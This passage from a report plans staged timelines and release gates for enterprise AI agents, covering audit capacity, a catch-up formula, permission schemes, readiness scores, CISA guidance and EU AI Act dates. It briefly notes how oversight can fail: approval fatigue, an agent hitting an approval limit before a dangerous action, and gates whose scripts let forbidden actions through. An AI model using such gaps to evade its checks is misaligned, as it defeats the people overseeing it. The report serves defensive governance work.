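A realistic timeline would need to specify which agents it covers, what safeguard they must have, how well tested it must be, and what share of those agents must have it. Without these details, nobody could check a promise that AI agents will be safe by 2028. A promise that people could check might say that by December 2028, at least 90 percent of the agents that can pay suppliers at companies with revenue above $1 billion will have a payment limit outside the model, and someone independent of the vendor will have tested that limit in the previous six months. If that turned out to be wrong, people could measure by how much.

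The forecaster also has to show that the work is possible. Suppose there are 10,000 such agents and each test takes one person two days. Testing every agent twice a year takes 40,000 working days, or about 174 testers working 230 days each. At an assumed $5,000 per person-week, that costs $40 million a year, or $4,000 per agent. The testers also need access to every company's payment service. Ordinary auditors could do the testing, so it wouldn't require any of the few hundred specialists who test frontier models.

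A plan also needs a rule for delays. NIST's overlays of security controls, for example, are already late. Suppose the invoice company had planned to let its agent pay without a clerk once NIST finished the overlay for single agents. Until the overlay is ready, the company could keep the clerk, lower the payment limit, or go ahead anyway. If it hasn't chosen beforehand, the managers who want the savings will probably make the decision.

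### What has to come first

Monitoring depends on logs and on agents having their own identities, since no alarm can distinguish an agent from a clerk if both use the same password. Testing also depends on logs. Wattamwar and colleagues call an evaluator "effectively blind" without a full record of the agent's steps.

Incident data depends on monitoring at many companies. If one agent in 100 has a serious incident each year, a company with 200 agents will see about two, too few to estimate a rate. An insurer with data on 10,000 agents would see about 100.

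Audits can start before anyone agrees on tests, but without shared tests nobody can compare the results. Wattamwar and colleagues describe evaluation tools that work only with particular agent software. They propose a common format that would let the same checks run on any agent's output, tool calls and audit records, but they present it as work in progress and leave validation for later. Insurers and regulators need comparable audits to decide which agents qualify, and insurers also need incident data to set prices.

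The durations below are assumptions. The slow case for tests uses the three years ISO usually takes to develop a standard, and the slow case for audits uses the 28 months that mandatory audits took to begin under Sarbanes-Oxley. The slow case for insurance allows time for two annual renewals.

| Step | What it depends on | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities and logs | A list of the company's agents | 3 months | 12 months |
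| Monitoring with tuned alarms | Identities and logs | 1 month | 3 months |
| Useful incident data | Monitoring at many companies | 12 months | 24 months |
| Agreed tests | Experts to write them | 12 months | 36 months |
| Comparable audits | Agreed tests and trained auditors | 12 months | 28 months |
| Insurance terms and enforcement | Comparable audits and incident data | 12 months | 24 months |

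The longest sequence of steps goes from agreed tests through audits to insurance and enforcement. It takes 36 to 88 months, so if work starts in December 2026, it will end between December 2029 and April 2034. Getting from identities to useful incident data takes 16 to 39 months, and companies can do that work while committees write the tests. Faster work on identity would prevent losses in the meantime, but it wouldn't make insured and audited agents available any sooner.

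Companies can set payment limits, practise undoing mistakes and rehearse a shutdown now, without waiting for anyone else. Audit firms can also start training people on draft tests. If early training cut the slow-case estimate for audits from 28 months to 12, the longest chain would shrink from 88 months to 72. Trial audits would also show which draft requirements an auditor can't test.

### How fast capacity has to grow

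A chain of tasks gives the earliest date when a safeguard could exist, but not whether there will be enough of it. Let need be the number of agent checks that ought to happen each month, and capacity the number that people and tools can do. Suppose need doubles every a months, capacity doubles every b months, and capacity now covers 1/k of need. If N is today's need, then after t months:

need = N × 2^(t/a)

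capacity = (N/k) × 2^(t/b)

They are equal when 2^(t/b − t/a) = k. Taking logarithms gives the time to catch up:

t = log₂(k) / (1/b − 1/a)

Suppose capacity covers an eighth of need, and need doubles every 24 months. To catch up, capacity must double three more times than need does. If capacity doubles every 12 months, that takes 3 / (1/12 − 1/24), or 72 months. If it doubles every six months, catching up takes 24 months. If it doubles every 20 months, catching up takes 30 years, and if it takes 24 months or more to double, it never catches up.

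The growth rates matter more than the starting gap. If capacity started at only a sixteenth of need, catching up would take 96 months instead of 72 when capacity doubles every year, and 32 months instead of 24 when it doubles every six months. So hiring a batch of testers once helps less than finding a way to keep doubling the number of checks.

Real values for the formula are hard to find. McKinsey found that the share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, which implies doubling about every 21 months. Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in five months, or doubled about every two months. No training scheme for auditors could keep up with Codex's growth, though automated testing might for a while. Nobody has measured k. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 deployments and 300 evaluators, k would be a little over 4, but the number of deployments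 was invented.

Adoption also levels off. The share of companies using agents can grow only 2.5-fold from 40 percent before it reaches 100. If need stopped growing at 2.5 times today's level, capacity would have to grow 20-fold, because it starts at an eighth of today's need. That would take about 52 months if capacity doubled every year, instead of the 72 months it would take if need kept growing. If capacity doubled every two years, it would catch up in about 104 months, instead of never. But companies that already use agents can keep adding more, so need may go on growing after the share of companies stops.

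The formula also treats every check as equally good. If a new tool lets testers do twice as many checks but misses half the faults the old method found, the calculated capacity doubles but the number of faults found stays the same.

### Published release criteria

Several recent proposals set out what a company should require before it gives an agent more power. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes a scheme from ExxonMobil, where all six authors work. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-level scale, and this rating limits how much they may permit it to do. They then lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest permission level, the company redesigns the application.

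At the middle level of permission, an agent may carry out a workflow under supervision. A person must approve each action, or the company must be able to reverse it or otherwise limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues treat a change to stored code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. They expect most applications to stay at this level or below, which suggests at least one large company doesn't plan to let most of its agents act unsupervised.

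*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies similar distinctions to agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running programs across many computers. Agents may read anything in their scope without approval. They may also change a development copy freely, but they need approval to change live systems and may not delete anything on them. Each approval covers one exact action and then expires, so in the invoice case, an attacker couldn't use the clerk's approval of a $700 payment to send $900 to someone else.

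*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) already uses a scheme of this kind for agents that help scientists run large computations. The agents can read files and edit the user's own workflow without approval, but they need approval to submit any job. The developers will relax this requirement only for kinds of action that have a record of working without human correction.

A company also has to decide what evidence justifies giving an agent more authority. Under the rules in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), expired or contradicted evidence can't justify an increase, and success in a sandbox justifies only small, closely monitored steps in real use. Evidence that an agent analyses invoices well also can't justify letting it pay them on its own. These rules seem sensible, but the paper's experiments tested agents losing and regaining authority, not gradually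 earning more.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, orders the tests in three stages. An agent first has to do no worse than before on a fixed set of cases. It then faces attacks and long tasks in a sandbox. Finally, it works alongside the existing process or on a small share of real cases, with a quick way to roll back. In *Soei* (2026), a coding agent automatically loses its higher level of autonomy if a model upgrade makes its results worse than a set threshold, until it passes again.

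Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, goes further and calculates a score. His index rates an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, compliance with rules, and governance, such as having an owner and a way to roll back. With equal weights, the score is the geometric mean:

score = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

An agent needs a score of 65 to be rated ready with caveats and 85 to be rated ready. Some faults, such as a prohibited use or a serious safety failure, cap the score at 64. Missing evidence also blocks release, so the invoice company must show who owns its agent before releasing it.

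Bousetouane tested the index on 12 setups in healthcare and finance, then gave each one a separate set of difficult, unseen cases. Eight failed. When each passing setup was compared with each failing one, the passing setup had the higher score in 98 percent of comparisons, counting a tie as half. All three setups that scored above 85 passed, but two of the three rated ready with caveats failed. One of them scored only 52 for behaviour but above 90 for everything else, which gave it an overall score of 80. A company using the lower threshold of 65 would have released that agent despite its poor behaviour.

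The trial doesn't show whether the cap helps. All six blocked setups scored below 57 anyway, so the cap changed none of the published scores. The trial also tested only twelve setups, using models much weaker than current ones, and Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the index. The index's most useful idea is that some faults, such as the invoice agent being able to edit the supplier file, should stop a release whatever the average score.

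### Deadlines or gates?

The guidance on agents that CISA (2026) and five allied agencies released on 1 May sets conditions for wider deployment but no dates. Under the text published by the Australian Signals Directorate, companies should deploy agents gradually and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce their access and autonomy. The guidance also says that the people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

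The guidance doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so two companies can follow it and tolerate very different rates. It is stricter about which tasks agents should do, advising companies to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature. Taken literally, this would rule out using agents for most payments, even with good payment limits. That seems too strict for small payments to known suppliers, where the company can calculate its maximum loss.

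Fixed deadlines have their own advantages, and EU lawmakers chose them when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, described in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the duties would have applied six or 12 months, depending on the system, after the Commission confirmed that adequate support existed, and by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026) reports that they hoped this would be clearer and more predictable.

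The choice between a fixed date and a gate, a condition that must be met first, depends on what happens when preparations run late. If a duty to protect people takes effect only after a gate is passed, delay leaves them unprotected, and companies that dislike the duty have a reason to cause delay. A fixed date avoids this. But if an agent receives new powers on a fixed date, delay leaves it running without safeguards, so a gate is safer. A good plan would therefore set deadlines for building safeguards and use gates for expanding agents' powers.

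### A staged timeline from December 2026

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, based on the durations assumed earlier. A kind of agent is "covered" when, at most companies with revenue above $1 billion, 90 percent of those agents have passed the gate and someone has checked the result. The two EU dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

| Agents or duty | Gate | A careful company could pass | Most large companies covered |
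|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that only read | Own identity, access no wider than the user's, logs, no way to send data outside | December 2026 to March 2027 | December 2027 to December 2028 |
| EU duties for listed high-risk uses | None: the law fixes the date | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Agents with reversible actions | All of the above, plus tuned alarms, a tested way to undo each action, and planted errors found in time to undo them | December 2026 to September 2027 | April 2028 to March 2030 |
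| EU duties for AI in regulated products | None: the law fixes the date | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Agents with irreversible actions | All applicable controls above, plus fixed limits outside the model, thousands of varied test cases, a rehearsed shutdown and an independent audit | June 2027 to June 2028 | December 2029 to April 2034 |

The estimate for read-only agents assumes that taking inventory of them is the slowest step. Nearly half of the companies in the Cequence survey had no reliable inventory. The early date allows companies one year to finish one, and the late date allows two years. A careful company with a handful of agents could finish by March.

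Agents with reversible actions take longer because an action is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days but finds errors after three months, its agents belong in the group with irreversible actions. Large companies need 16 to 39 months to get from identities to useful incident data, but a company that already has tuned alarms and tested rollbacks could pass now. An invoice agent restricted to small payments to known suppliers comes close to the reversible group, because an honest supplier will usually return an overpayment.

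For agents that can take irreversible actions, the estimated range for large companies covers the time needed to put agreed tests, audits and insurance in place. The range is wide because the early date depends on industry agreeing on tests within a year, while the late date allows time for a formal standard. A careful company can write its own tests and pay for one audit without waiting for either. This is assumed to take six to 18 months, mostly to build varied test cases and find a qualified auditor.

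The legal dates don't match the gates. A recruitment agent that reads CVs and ranks applicants changes no records, but the EU treats recruitment as high-risk, and an applicant the agent wrongly ranks last may never find out. A company should therefore put that agent through the strictest gate it can.

These ranges would all change if a serious incident led to a new law, or if automated testing improved much faster than expected. Missing a deadline in the longest chain by a year would also delay the end of that chain by a year, unless later steps could start from a draft.

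### The case against gates

Gates cost money. If the invoice agent saves the company $3,000 a month, a three-month wait costs $9,000. An audit that takes six person-weeks costs $30,000 at the rate assumed earlier, or ten months of savings, so a small company could reasonably decide that the agent isn't worth it. If the auditor could rely on an audit of the platform and spend one week on the company's own settings, the cost would fall to $5,000. Without shared audits, strict gates would favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more invoices.

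The benefits lost by waiting can matter more than money. An agent that finds overlooked test results might help patients during the year a hospital spends waiting for an audit. Agents can also improve during the wait. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic sells the product, and its staff know it unusually well, but the figures suggest that a gate designed for last year's model can remain in place after it is no longer needed.

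Asking a person to approve every action is an especially poor safeguard, because people soon approve requests out of habit. The tianpan.co blog post *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026) suggests allowing about two approval requests per session and saving them for irreversible or uncertain actions. There is no evidence that two is the right number, and an agent could reach a fixed limit before it attempts a dangerous action.

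A gate can also be in place but fail to block actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a queue built to hold decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make. When a required component was missing, some of the scripts let actions through. A company that believes it has a gate may give the agent more access than it otherwise would, so a broken gate can be worse than none. The remedy is to test the gate, for example by switching off the approval service and checking that the next payment fails.

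The most serious objection may be that people avoid strict reviews. Suppose employees want to use 100 agents. They submit 95 to a quick review that catches 70 percent of dangerous faults, but would submit only 60 to a thorough one that catches 95 percent. If faults are equally common in all the agents, the quick review catches about 67 percent of them overall and the thorough one 57 percent, because 40 agents are never submitted to it. These numbers are invented, but about a fifth of the organisations in the AvePoint survey couldn't account for agents that employees used without approval. A company can reduce the temptation to avoid review by approving read-only agents within a day and saving the thorough review for agents that can do lasting damage. It can also make the thorough review harder to avoid, for example by having the payment service accept only registered agents, so that unapproved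 ones can't make payments.
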